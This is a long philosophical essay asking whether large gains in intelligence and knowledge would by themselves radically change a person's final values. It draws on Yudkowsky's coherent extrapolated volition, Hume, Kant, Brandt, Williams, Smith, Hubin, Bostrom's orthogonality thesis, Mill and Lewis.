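# Would greater intelligence and more knowledge radically change human values?

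## What the hypothesis says and why it matters

Philosophers disagree about how much learning and reasoning can change what people want. The radical-change hypothesis is the claim that large gains in intelligence and knowledge would by themselves replace or reorder most of a person's important final values. A final value is something a person wants for its own sake, as many parents want their children to be happy. According to the hypothesis, someone who thought a thousand times faster and knew vastly more would care about very different things, whereas its critics expect such a person to pursue familiar aims with more skill.

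The best-known wording comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In it, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people should give a machine far cleverer than themselves the goal of acting on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", with some further conditions. Nobody knows whether that wish would resemble the wishes people have now.

A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates how much human wants can differ. A hunter-gatherer cares about hunting and becoming chief. A modern computer scientist wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, could end up entirely blank. The two men differ in upbringing, tools and company as well as in knowledge, and there is no obvious reason to think that either has the better brain. Both may also want, underneath, the respect of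 their peers and the pleasure of doing something difficult well. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that posthumans, descendants of present humans whose capacities greatly exceed the current human range, would differ from us even more.

### Final values and instrumental preferences

Suppose a voter supports a night curfew for teenagers because she wants fewer people hurt in her town. She then learns that such curfews don't reduce violence, so she stops supporting the policy, but she still wants fewer people hurt as much as she did before. Her support for the curfew was an instrumental preference, meaning she wanted it as a means to something else. Nobody disputes that new knowledge often changes these preferences by changing beliefs about the means. The hypothesis is about the values behind them, such as her wish that fewer people get hurt.

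Much apparent moral disagreement has the same structure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. The essay also describes how agreement can be misread. People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but because these are useful for almost any purpose, the agreement is little evidence that they share final values. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences will both recommend physical health, and neither needs to value it for itself. If both had enough power to shape a life exactly, their recommendations would differ, and the first might favour an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences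 left in it.

Trade-offs make the distinction harder to apply. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family until someone explains at length what revenge does to civilisations in the long run. He may have lost the desire, or he may feel it as strongly as before but have learned that revenge would sacrifice too much else that he wants. In the second case his choice has changed but his final values have not. For such a case to support the hypothesis, the desire itself would have to fade, or he would have to refuse sacrifices for revenge that he would once have knowingly made.

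### Thinking faster, reasoning better and knowing more

Gaining "intelligence and knowledge" can mean thinking faster, reasoning better, or knowing more. Thinking faster means taking the same mental steps in less time. A person sped up a thousandfold would get a thousand years of reflection out of one calendar year, but would reach only what they could have reached at normal speed with enough years and a good enough memory. Reasoning better means taking different steps, such as holding more considerations in mind at once, catching invalid inferences, and finding arguments that extra time alone would never have turned up. Knowing more means having more true beliefs, which a person can acquire without becoming quicker or more logical. Yudkowsky merges the first two, declaring "arbitrarily" that thinking faster also covers thinking smarter. The distinctions matter because a study that gives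 people facts is poor evidence about the effects of better reasoning, and a study that gives them an extra hour to think is poor evidence about the effects of better reasoning or more knowledge.

Self-knowledge counts as knowledge. In another of Arbital's examples, a man believes he campaigns against green shoes out of goodness, then sees from a printout of his emotions that he mostly feels bitterness towards the people who wear them. Arbital groups this kind of discovery with greater self-control, but self-control lets some desires overrule others without requiring any new belief. First-hand experience is an unclear case. Living through another creature's pain would teach a person something, but it might also affect them much as a drug does.

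The words "by themselves" are there to exclude other causes of value change:

- Drugs and brain injuries can alter what people want without giving them a reason or a fact.
- Culture can do it through pressure. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until the US government pushed hard against it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation forbidding plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.
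- Selection changes a population without changing anyone's mind. If people who care about the distant future save more and have more children, their values will come to control more of the world's wealth.
- Deliberate self-modification could go furthest of all, since people might one day redesign their bodies, or copy their minds into computers and edit the copies.

Self-modification is hard to classify under the definition, because only a very capable civilisation could do much of it. Whether it supports the hypothesis depends on the reason for the edit. If a woman rewrites her desires to serve values she already had, the new desires come from the editing, so they don't support the hypothesis. If learning and reflection first led her to want, for its own sake, to become another kind of being, that change in her values supports the hypothesis before she edits anything.

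Real posthumans would probably undergo all of these influences at once. The prediction that our distant descendants will have very different values is therefore much safer than the radical-change hypothesis, and a person can consistently be confident of the prediction while doubting the hypothesis.

### When a change counts as radical

Unless we set a threshold, almost any change in values could count as radical. A workable test starts by recording a person's values before she becomes more intelligent and knowledgeable. She could choose from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things valuable for their own sake, which Arbital cites. It includes life, consciousness, activity, health, pleasure, happiness and 25 other items. She picks the ten that matter most to her and says which she would favour when any two conflict. Afterwards she does this again, and the comparison excludes differences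 that come only from changed beliefs about how to achieve these ends or what she would have to give up for them.

The change is radical if at least six of the ten have dropped out of her list, or if she now decides at least 15 of the 45 possible pairings the other way. Shuffling ten items at random reverses 22.5 pairings on average, so a new ranking unrelated to the old one would usually meet the second threshold. Both thresholds are conventions, set in advance so that no one can choose them after seeing the result.

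Someone who stopped caring about friendship, pleasure, fairness, family, beauty and her own survival would have radically changed her values, whatever replaced them. Giving up gossip for number theory would not count as a radical change. Neither would starting to care about fish on learning that they feel pain, if the person already cared about suffering and was only extending that concern to more creatures. The hypothesis predicts that most people's values would change radically if their intelligence and knowledge rose well beyond the range found among living people.

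### Change, convergence and improvement

There are three separate questions: whether values would change, whether different people's values would converge, and whether the change would be an improvement. Writers often answer two of them together. On its blog, Oxford University Press (2015) contrasted a Kantian view, on which extra knowledge should change desires and the desires of rational beings will eventually converge, with the Humean view, on which an agent can have any desires however much it knows. A third possible view is that knowledge changes everyone's desires, but in different directions.

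Forethought takes seriously the possibility that reflection would drive people's values apart, and compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles small differences in heading will leave them far apart. If the analogy holds, people agree as much as they do partly because they have reflected so little, and more reflection would change their values more and leave them agreeing less. This is an analogy rather than a finding, but it does show that doubting whether values would converge is no reason to doubt that they would change.

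Arbital points out that "not every change is an improvement." Improvement is hard to judge because the judge's own standards were shaped by history. Forethought observes that people with modern Western values naturally approve of the events that led to those values, and that a Soviet victory in the Cold War might have left people approving of something more authoritarian. A *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes two opposed views of what a great future requires. On one, its values must be recognisably human, and an inhuman future might seem empty even if nothing in it was offensive. On the other, it must be radically different from humanity today, in its values and perhaps in the kind of beings who live there. Two people could agree about every psychological fact and still disagree about which view is right.

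People might not act on what a better-informed version of themselves would want. Forethought suspects that many would regard that version as an undesirably alien creature and ignore its advice. Ignoring it would not count against the hypothesis, which concerns what people would want after gaining intelligence and knowledge.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Idealisation means working out what a person would want with more information, better reasoning or more time to reflect. Yudkowsky proposes idealising the whole human species. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and decides on box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's volition, which is for box B because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. Under the proposal, a machine would make the same kind of inference for everyone, about everything, and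 act where the results agree.

Yudkowsky illustrates the definition's "knew more" clause with the case of Fred and the boxes. For "thought faster", he imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Only the means change in these examples, because Fred still wants the diamond and the other person still wants the banana. So the famous phrase does not presuppose the radical-change hypothesis.

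The clause about being more the people we wished we were introduces deeper change. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, which he disguises from himself as concern for Steve's victims. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him, and Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This result depends on Fred's wish to be a better man and on an imagined change in his emotions. In the last clause, people also grow up further together, which adds social influence. Coherent extrapolated volition thus mixes gains in intelligence and knowledge with causes that the radical-change hypothesis excludes, so even a perfect computation of it would not settle the hypothesis.

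Yudkowsky names three ways in which an extrapolation can go badly. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result is unpredictable or random | A 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The result contradicts itself | Not wanting the banana if you get it, and complaining if you do not |
| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the present person | A wish that the present person finds incomprehensible |

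Yudkowsky distinguishes three distances between a person and their volition. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the volition once someone explained it, and at medium distance they would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Long distance need not mean a radical change in values. A beginner may be unable to make sense of a grandmaster's move even though both players want checkmate, and a posthuman's plans could baffle us in the same way while serving ends we share. Yudkowsky does describe one long-distance case that would involve a new final value, in which our future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that anyone now could grasp. He would give such distant selves a strong veto but only a weak power to command, so he would try to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes but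 would not fill present lives with cheesecake.

In the 2004 text, coherence means strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are neither spread nor muddled, without strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a firm wish in 10% of humanity could cancel a weak and muddled one in 60%. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement, chiefly that many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact or poor thinking. But he thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find, and he accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent. In that case the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". In a later remark, quoted on the Alignment Forum's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he stressed that "coherent" means the machine should act only on the parts of volitions that cohere, not that volitions will cohere. Arbital is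 more confident, and argues that if people agree about not dying and disagree about pizza toppings, the machine should prevent the deaths and leave the pizza alone. If people seem to agree about nothing, Arbital's view is that the designers probably chose a silly method of extrapolation.

The essay is a design sketch, and Yudkowsky called it obsolete in the essay itself. Its only unqualified prediction about change is that something in the far future will horrify us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. Politics, wealth and culture changed over those two centuries as well as knowledge, so the comparison only weakly supports the hypothesis.

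### What depends on the answer

Nick Bostrom's speculations about posthuman values depend on the answer, as does the simulation argument, which needs an assumption about whether posthumans would want to simulate their ancestors. Some practical priorities also depend on it. In 2018 Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, asked whether preventing human extinction makes the long-term future better. That depends on what future agents will do with their power, and therefore on what they will want.

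Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare future agents' preferences with our reflected preferences, the ones we would have after an idealised process of reflection. The two could be parallel, anti-parallel (future agents value exactly what we would disvalue) or orthogonal (each side is indifferent to what the other cares about). If future agents care about moral reflection, they will have more intelligence, facts, philosophy and time for it than we do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect some overlap with our reflected preferences, though they find its size hard to estimate. If the preferences differ, an exact reversal is very unlikely because the space of possible preferences is so large. An imaginary machine that wants only paperclips, for example, has no particular aversion to flourishing lives. On this argument, powerful agents would produce much that we would value on reflection and little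 that was designed to be bad. That makes the expected value of the future positive on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on those that give great priority to preventing suffering.

They acknowledge that indifference can still cause terrible harm. Factory farming arose from a taste for meat, not a wish to hurt animals. They also warn that human moral intuitions may depend on where reflection starts and may not converge across the species, in which case future preferences could "drift randomly". The drift could be fast and strong in digital minds, because they would lack the shared brain architecture that restrains human cultures.

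Radical change in values threatens the argument only if values fail to converge. The argument judges the future by our reflected preferences, so future agents could lose nearly every value that people hold today and still overlap with us completely, provided that our own reflection would have led us to the same values. MacAskill's estimates give some idea of the stakes. In an earlier book he put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, below 1% of what it might be; the arguments about convergence and moral trade in the Forethought essay have since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. For someone who wants present human values to last, however, radical change would be a loss even if every reflective being agreed on the result.

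## Theory: can learning and reasoning change what people want for its own sake?

Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about whether thinking can change what a person ultimately wants. On the Humean view, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, reason and belief guide desires but cannot alone create or remove final desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. On the rationalist view, whose best-known defender is Immanuel Kant, reasoning well can itself lead a person to new final values. Neither view is enough to predict whether posthumans would want what we want, because both are about what reason is able to do, and working out how much anyone would change takes further premises.

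### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act. The argument has five steps:

1. There are two kinds of reasoning. Demonstration deals with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and probable reasoning deals with causes and effects in the world.
2. Demonstration moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the total only tells him how much money will do it.
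3. Probable reasoning moves nobody by itself either. We feel drawn to a thing because we expect pleasure from it, or averse to it because we expect pain, and the feeling then spreads to the thing's causes and effects. Reason finds the causal link. If we are indifferent to both ends of the link, finding it makes no difference to us.
4. So reason alone cannot produce a motive.
5. Only a contrary motive can hold back a motive. Since reason cannot produce one, it cannot oppose a desire.

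Hume supports this by arguing that passions, his word for both desires and emotions, can't be false. Beliefs can be false because they represent the world, but passions represent nothing. A man's anger is no more a copy of something than his thirst or height is. Hume therefore claims, notoriously, that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no error of reason. He allows that we may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses means that won't work, but he says the fault lies in the belief.

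It doesn't follow that final desires stay the same. In step 3, beliefs about pleasure and pain produce new attractions and aversions all the time. In Hume's example, he wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and he stops wanting it when someone convinces him that it doesn't. This fits his principle, because his belief worked together with a standing liking for pleasant tastes, but learning something still removed a desire.

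The fruit is an easy case, because Hume may want it only as a means to the taste. The American philosopher Donald Hubin describes two harder cases in *Converging on values* (1999). In one, he loves dangerous sports for their own sake, then learns that they frighten his family. He wants even more strongly not to frighten them, so he has a motive to get rid of his love of danger. In the other, he wants his own happiness for its own sake, learns that this desire makes other people think him selfish and distrust him, and gives up the desire in order to be happy. In both cases, a new belief and an existing desire combine to remove a final desire, which the Humean view allows.

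The way a person loses a desire matters, because the radical-change hypothesis excludes deliberate self-modification. If climbing stops thrilling a man once he has seen his daughter's face, learning has changed him, but if he has to train himself out of the desire, learning has only given him a motive for the training. In both cases, the change depends on some other desire. A Humean should therefore expect a person's final values to change where her desires conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, and to last otherwise. Hume's argument doesn't show how common such conflicts are, so it leaves radical change possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

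Hume also explains why people think that reason has changed them. Calm desires such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children cause so little disturbance that we mistake them for reason. He calls it strength of mind when calm passions prevail over violent ones. In a later, shorter restatement, he wrote that what people commonly call reason is itself a general and calm passion. On this account, a woman who grows wiser and stops brooding over insults has the same desires as before, but different ones now prevail. The radical-change hypothesis covers reordering desires as well as replacing them, though, so this change would still count if her calm desires overtook enough of the others.

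### The Kantian reply

Hume's argument assumes that reason can do only two things, and Kantians say it can do more. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that doubts about whether reason can motivate us depend on a prior doubt about whether reason has any content that could guide action. If it does have such content, Hume's argument can't show that a rational person would be unmoved by it.

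The Kantian therefore has to produce a principle of action that belongs to reason itself. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, reconstructs Kant's attempt roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent who is deciding what to do must regard the decision as her own, and cannot see it as the effect of some outside cause.
2. Her will is a cause, since it brings actions about, and causes operate by laws. So her will must have a law.
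3. The law cannot come from outside her will, or something else would be making the decision.
4. A law that borrows its authority from no other law, such as a divine command, can require only that her principles have the form of law. She must be able to will them as laws for every rational agent.
5. So the law of a rational will is the categorical imperative, Kant's rule that we should act only on principles of that kind.

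A man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it breaks this rule. He needs lenders to believe such promises, and they wouldn't if everyone who needed money did the same.

Kant worried that someone could follow all this and remain unmoved, because he couldn't see how a mere thought could produce a feeling. He saw no such difficulty with exercising for one's health, where the desire for health seems to supply the motive. Korsgaard thinks he was wrong to treat the cases differently. Wanting to be healthy may cause someone to want to exercise, but people want many things they don't intend to pursue. They must take the means to an end only once they *will* it, that is, commit themselves to bringing it about. This requirement applies to every rational agent, whatever they happen to desire. So reason already has one principle of action that doesn't depend on desire, and the categorical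 imperative would be another.

A Humean can answer that willing an end is just wanting it strongly enough to act, and that someone who does nothing for her health doesn't want it that much. If so, there is no extra rule to explain. Philosophers still disagree about this.

Even if the Kantians are right, the change in a person's values might be modest, because the categorical imperative mostly limits how people may act. A reader commenting on the Oxford University Press blog post objected to its summary of Kant on these grounds, saying that the principle is purely formal and directs nobody towards any particular end. Kant did think that morality requires some ends. But as Korsgaard explains, he treated inclinations as personal tastes, which we have reason to satisfy because doing so makes us happy, provided that morality doesn't forbid it. A perfectly rational woman could go on loving opera,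 chess and her grandchildren while refusing to lie for the sake of any of them. If Kant's argument succeeds, it shows that reason can give a person a new commitment and put it above her other values, but not that she would lose most of those values.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that we should judge desires by exposing them to facts, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. According to Sennett in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly calls to mind the relevant information about something she wants, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Nothing else may influence her, so Brandt rules out the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive this process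 or arise from it, and irrational if it would fade. Brandt intends the test mainly for intrinsic desires, which are desires for things a person would still want if she ignored everything they might lead to.

Brandt drew on the psychology of conditioning to explain why facts should be able to change what we want. We pick up many desires and aversions by association, and Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* lists the ways Brandt thinks we can lose them. We can pair the thing with something unpleasant, or stop pairing it with something pleasant until the attraction fades. Most importantly for Brandt, we can discriminate, which means reminding ourselves how a thing differs from others that resemble it.

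Suppose a woman was bitten by a dog when she was six. She now dislikes dogs, and not only because she expects them to bite, since even a spaniel asleep behind a window spoils her mood. Under Brandt's procedure, whenever she meets a dog, she pictures the chained, half-starved dog that bit her, and then the hundreds of dogs that have walked past her since without incident. Her dislike came from generalising from one untypical dog, so it should fade as she repeatedly distinguishes other dogs from that one.

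The same woman wants her daughter to be happy. She can dwell on every relevant fact, including that evolution gave most parents this desire and that her daughter will sometimes be ungrateful. None of these facts reveals a mistake like the one about dogs, so she would probably keep this desire.

Brandt thought reflection could also dissolve several other kinds of desire. A man may want to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents long for him to be financially secure, when they only want him to be happy. Someone's culture may have taught her to look down on a humble job she would enjoy. A drive for wealth, power or recognition may come from a childhood without them. Piper doubts that reflection would dissolve this last kind of desire. A rich man who thinks back on his early poverty may congratulate himself on how far he has come and want money as much as ever.

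Sennett raises a related objection with the case of an alcoholic who still drinks after losing his job, family and friends. If no amount of information would remove his craving, the craving is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted this implication for desires learned so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish them. Sennett thinks it is a serious mistake in a theory of rationality.

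The concession is useful for predicting how people would change, though, because it means Brandt himself expected some desires to persist no matter how much information a person had.

How many desires Brandt's procedure would remove is a question for psychology. It is likely to change someone's values radically only if their main values mostly rest on mistakes like the one about dogs. A craving for status more plausibly rests on such mistakes than the wish for life, health or pleasure does.

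Brandt's theory also shows how little the Humean view rules out. He held that belief alone never motivates anyone. Yet Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that in some cases Brandt's procedure seems to work without the help of a desire. A 20-year-old knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but 60 is too far off to worry her. If facts and logic can still extinguish her desire to start smoking, they have changed what she does without the help of any desire she has now.

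### Williams on reasoning from existing motives

In *Internal and external reasons*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams argues that a person's reasons to act depend on her "subjective motivational set", which includes desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things. She has a reason to do something only if it would serve some element of this set, and a false belief that it would does not give her one. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin has no reason to drink it, though he thinks he does. Smith (2004) reads this as a theory of idealisation, in which a person's reasons come from the desires she would have if they conformed to certain principles of reason.

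Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. They might say that he has a reason to enlist regardless of what he wants. Williams thinks claims of this kind are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. To reason his way to a desire to enlist, Owen would have to start from something he already cares about, and nothing he cares about would lead him to that desire. A moving speech from his family might make him want to enlist, but that wouldn't show that he had deliberated correctly.

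Williams thinks that deliberation can both add to a person's motivational set and subtract from it, so this is not an argument that a cleverer Owen would keep his values. Someone who imagines in concrete detail what a hoped-for change would be like may stop wanting it, and imagination can also create new desires. Williams declines to say where reasoning ends, finding "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion".

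That vagueness complicates the radical-change hypothesis, which attributes the change to intelligence and knowledge alone. If a year of reading ends in a religious conversion, it is unclear how much of the change came from the reading. Williams's account allows for radical change, but the change has to start from what the person already cares about.

### Smith on convergence, and Hubin's objection

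In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made the much stronger claim that all fully rational agents would converge on at least some desires about how to act in given circumstances, whatever desires they started with. A fully rational agent, in his account, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. If he was right, anyone who now lacks those desires would acquire them by becoming fully rational.

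Most of the change in final desires comes from correct deliberation, which for Smith is largely a search for systematic justification. A person tries to fit her desires into a more coherent and unified whole, and gains or loses final desires along the way. Hubin gives a case that suits Smith's view well. Two people want their friends to flourish but don't care about strangers. They can find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so both come to want everyone to flourish. This is a real change in what they want for its own sake, but it extends a concern they already had, and it needn't change many of their other desires.

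Hubin doubts that the method would bring people to agree if their desires start far apart. Correcting beliefs can settle a dispute about welfare policy if the two sides disagree only about what the policies do. It is unlikely to settle a conflict between someone who wants other people to flourish for its own sake and someone who wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. Hubin sees no reason to think these two would ever agree, even if they had all the facts and unlimited time to organise their desires. Perhaps nobody wants others to suffer and die for its own sake, or perhaps everyone who does has other desires that would lead them to agree. Hubin would call that a lucky fact about human nature, since reason alone didn't guarantee it.

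He also questions whether tidier desires are more rational. Suppose he wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. He could change his desires to want all the berries and none of the citrus, but it is hard to say what error this would correct.

Sobel likewise argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) that Smith never adequately justified his confidence in convergence. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says his earlier book was wrong about how reason can criticise intrinsic desires, and he looks for a better account in the metaphysics of agency.

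None of this makes values more stable, and some of Hubin's points against convergence are reasons to expect change. He imagines two people who differ slightly about how progressive income tax should be. As they learn more and make their desires more systematic, one comes to long for a radically egalitarian society and the other for laissez-faire. They disagree more than before because what each of them wants has changed a lot.

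Hubin also calls one set of desires an *admissible successor* to another if an agent can get from the old set to the new one purely by losing false beliefs, gaining relevant true ones and deliberating correctly. He thinks it almost certain that some sets have at least two admissible successors, much as many theories can fit the same observations. A person with such a set has no single set of desires that she would hold if she were fully rational. Arbitrary features of her psychology would determine which successor she reached. One faultless course of reflection might change her values radically while another left most of them in place, so at best one could give the probability of each outcome.

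If Smith was right that reason leads everyone to certain values, whether most people would change radically depends on how far their present values are from the rational ones. Someone might rank her ten most important final values with concern for strangers last. If reason moved that concern to the top and left the rest in order, nine of the 45 pairings would reverse, well short of the 15 that count as radical. If reason moved her bottom two values to the top, 16 would reverse, and the change would be radical.

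A rationalist who thinks that reason requires roughly ordinary decency should therefore expect mild change. To predict radical change, a rationalist needs a further premise, such as that most people are badly wrong about what matters. The post from Oxford University Press offers another such premise, but only as a possibility. In trying to understand the universe completely, superintelligent beings might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and freely abandon their old aims to serve it.

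### Possible minds and particular people

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which often comes up in this debate, holds that possible agents could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is writing about artificial minds, and one of his examples is a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some weak exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

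The thesis fits well with Hume's theory of motivation, but Bostrom points out that it doesn't depend on that theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Since Bostrom's definition doesn't include the ability to criticize ends, a Kantian can accept the thesis and still hold that a fully rational agent would have particular values.

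The orthogonality thesis also doesn't describe how any one mind changes as it becomes more intelligent. Every combination of intelligence and goals might be possible even if raising a particular person's intelligence reliably changed her goals. Similarly, a gas can have almost any temperature at almost any volume, given the right pressure, yet a balloon still swells when someone heats it. The thesis would be true whether every human who became superintelligent kept all her values or lost them all. It does undermine one argument for radical change, that any sufficiently intelligent mind must end up with the same goals, but otherwise it doesn't affect how likely radical change is.

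Bostrom thinks that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motivations and keep some of them after becoming superintelligent, although the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. He also argues that agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals, because a future self who has lost a goal won't pursue it. That would favour stable goals, but he observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are. People even choose such changes, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

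Forecasts about far more intelligent minds are also prone to bias. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his 2010 article, Chalmers noticed that the superintelligent beings Murray Shanahan imagined held the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself found appealing. Chalmers joked that, by the same reasoning, they would certainly be dualists like him.

In the 2010 article, Chalmers had considered what the dispute between Hume and Kant would mean for such minds. If Hume is right, a system could have any values at all, however intelligent and rational it is. If Kant is right, and intelligence brings rationality with it, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational, and might become more moral as it became more intelligent. Chalmers saw a gap in the Kantian argument, because a system might be intelligent without being rational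 in Kant's sense. He leaned towards Hume's view but wasn't certain.

Chalmers thought that enhanced or emulated people would probably keep the basic values of the humans they came from, while their less basic values shifted with their circumstances. Someone who wants to survive, for example, might come to care more about emulations after becoming one. But he also doubted whether human minds have the structure that discussions of AI often borrow from Hume, in which goals are separate from reasoning about facts. If the brain does not separate the two, learning could change a person's final values without giving them an argument for the change. Only studies of actual people can show how often this happens.

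## Theory: arguments that the change would be radical

Several arguments for radical change don't depend on settling the dispute between Hume and Kant. The oldest draws on the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some pleasures are better in kind, not only in amount.

### Competent judges

Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both well. If nearly all of these judges prefer one, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. Mill thought such judges clearly preferred pleasures that use the intellect and the imagination. He said no educated person would agree to become ignorant, even if ignorance would make them more contented. In his view, an ignorant person who disagrees has experienced only one side of the comparison.

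Mill was ranking pleasures that humans can have, but the same reasoning applies to pleasures that only posthumans could have. If posthumans could enjoy things that we can't, they would be the competent judges. They might rank their own pleasures above ours as firmly as Mill's educated person ranks poetry above a good dinner. That person still enjoys the dinner, so Mill's argument supports a reordering of values more than a replacement of them.

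Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, suspects that we can't understand what posthumans would care about, just as chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships. He thinks we lack the brainpower, as we do for picturing a 200-dimensional sphere or remembering every book in the Library of Congress. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees unexplored plains, forests and a sea stretching to the horizon. Bostrom argues that it would be odd if everything of great value happened to lie in the valley.

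Bostrom also applies Mill's test to living people. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. The patients' surrogates expected them to give up much more time than they would. These findings show that people are bad at predicting what they would want in a life they haven't lived. But these patients mostly wanted to go on living, as nearly everyone does, so the findings don't show that experience gave them new final values.

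His evidence about intelligence is weaker. He thinks that people with great musical or intellectual gifts are at least as eager as others to develop them further, even when nobody will reward them for it. He imagines prisoners in permanent solitary confinement with books, paints and instruments, and guesses that the most gifted would work at least as hard as the rest. He bases this on anecdotes and his own observations, and acknowledges that if people become gifted through hard work, the most gifted may be those who cared most to begin with, in which case their interest produced their skill. The same problem applies to Mill's judges, since people who read a lot of poetry are mostly those who were already inclined to like it.

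### The dispositional theory of value

Bostrom denies that exploring posthuman values would mean giving up our own. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that a thing counts as one of your values exactly when, under ideal conditions, you would want to want it. You would have to know it perfectly, from the inside, and be thinking about it with complete clarity. Lewis says "want to want" rather than "want" to account for people like the addict who wants heroin but wishes he didn't. If he would still wish this under ideal conditions, heroin is not a value for him.

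The theory is called dispositional because it defines value by how you would respond under certain conditions. A glass is fragile in the same sense, because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, music too complex for any human to follow might already be a value for you, because you would want to want it if you could hear it properly. On this theory, becoming posthuman could reveal your values without changing them.

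This doesn't refute the radical-change hypothesis, which is about what people actually want for its own sake. A woman who comes to love posthuman music wants something she didn't want before, even if Lewis would say she valued it all along. The theory also doesn't predict what anyone would want under ideal conditions. Bostrom accepts that even the best judges alive today are far from perfectly rational or informed, and that they might stop valuing enhancement if they knew more.

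### Whether new goods replace old ones

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, distinguishes three ways in which values can change:

- **Replacement:** a new value takes the place of an old one. Anna changes her mind about the moral importance of animals and gives up meat.
- **Development:** a person gains a value without losing any. Bob, who values courage, comes to value compassion too.
- **Refinement:** a value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

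Bostrom mostly describes existing values developing. In his story of someone becoming posthuman, you stop watching four hours of television a day and start playing the saxophone in a jazz band and writing a novel. You spend less time in the pub talking about football, find friends with more serious interests, and join them to campaign for political prisoners. Gossip magazines still amuse you, and you feel more warmth towards the people you love. By your 170th birthday you have invented new art forms, and you and your friends play a game that combines dance, humour and several abilities no human has. Nearly all your activities have changed, but you still seem to want friendship, beauty, fun, understanding and less suffering in the world. Bostrom calls his position a conservative extension of traditional ethics. But he wrote the story to make posthuman life attractive to present readers, so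 it appeals to values they already have.

New goods could still change a person's values radically by outranking old ones. Suppose a woman lists her ten most important final values, and six posthuman goods then come to matter more to her than six of those values. The six old values would drop out of her top ten, and the change would count as radical even though she still cared about all of them.

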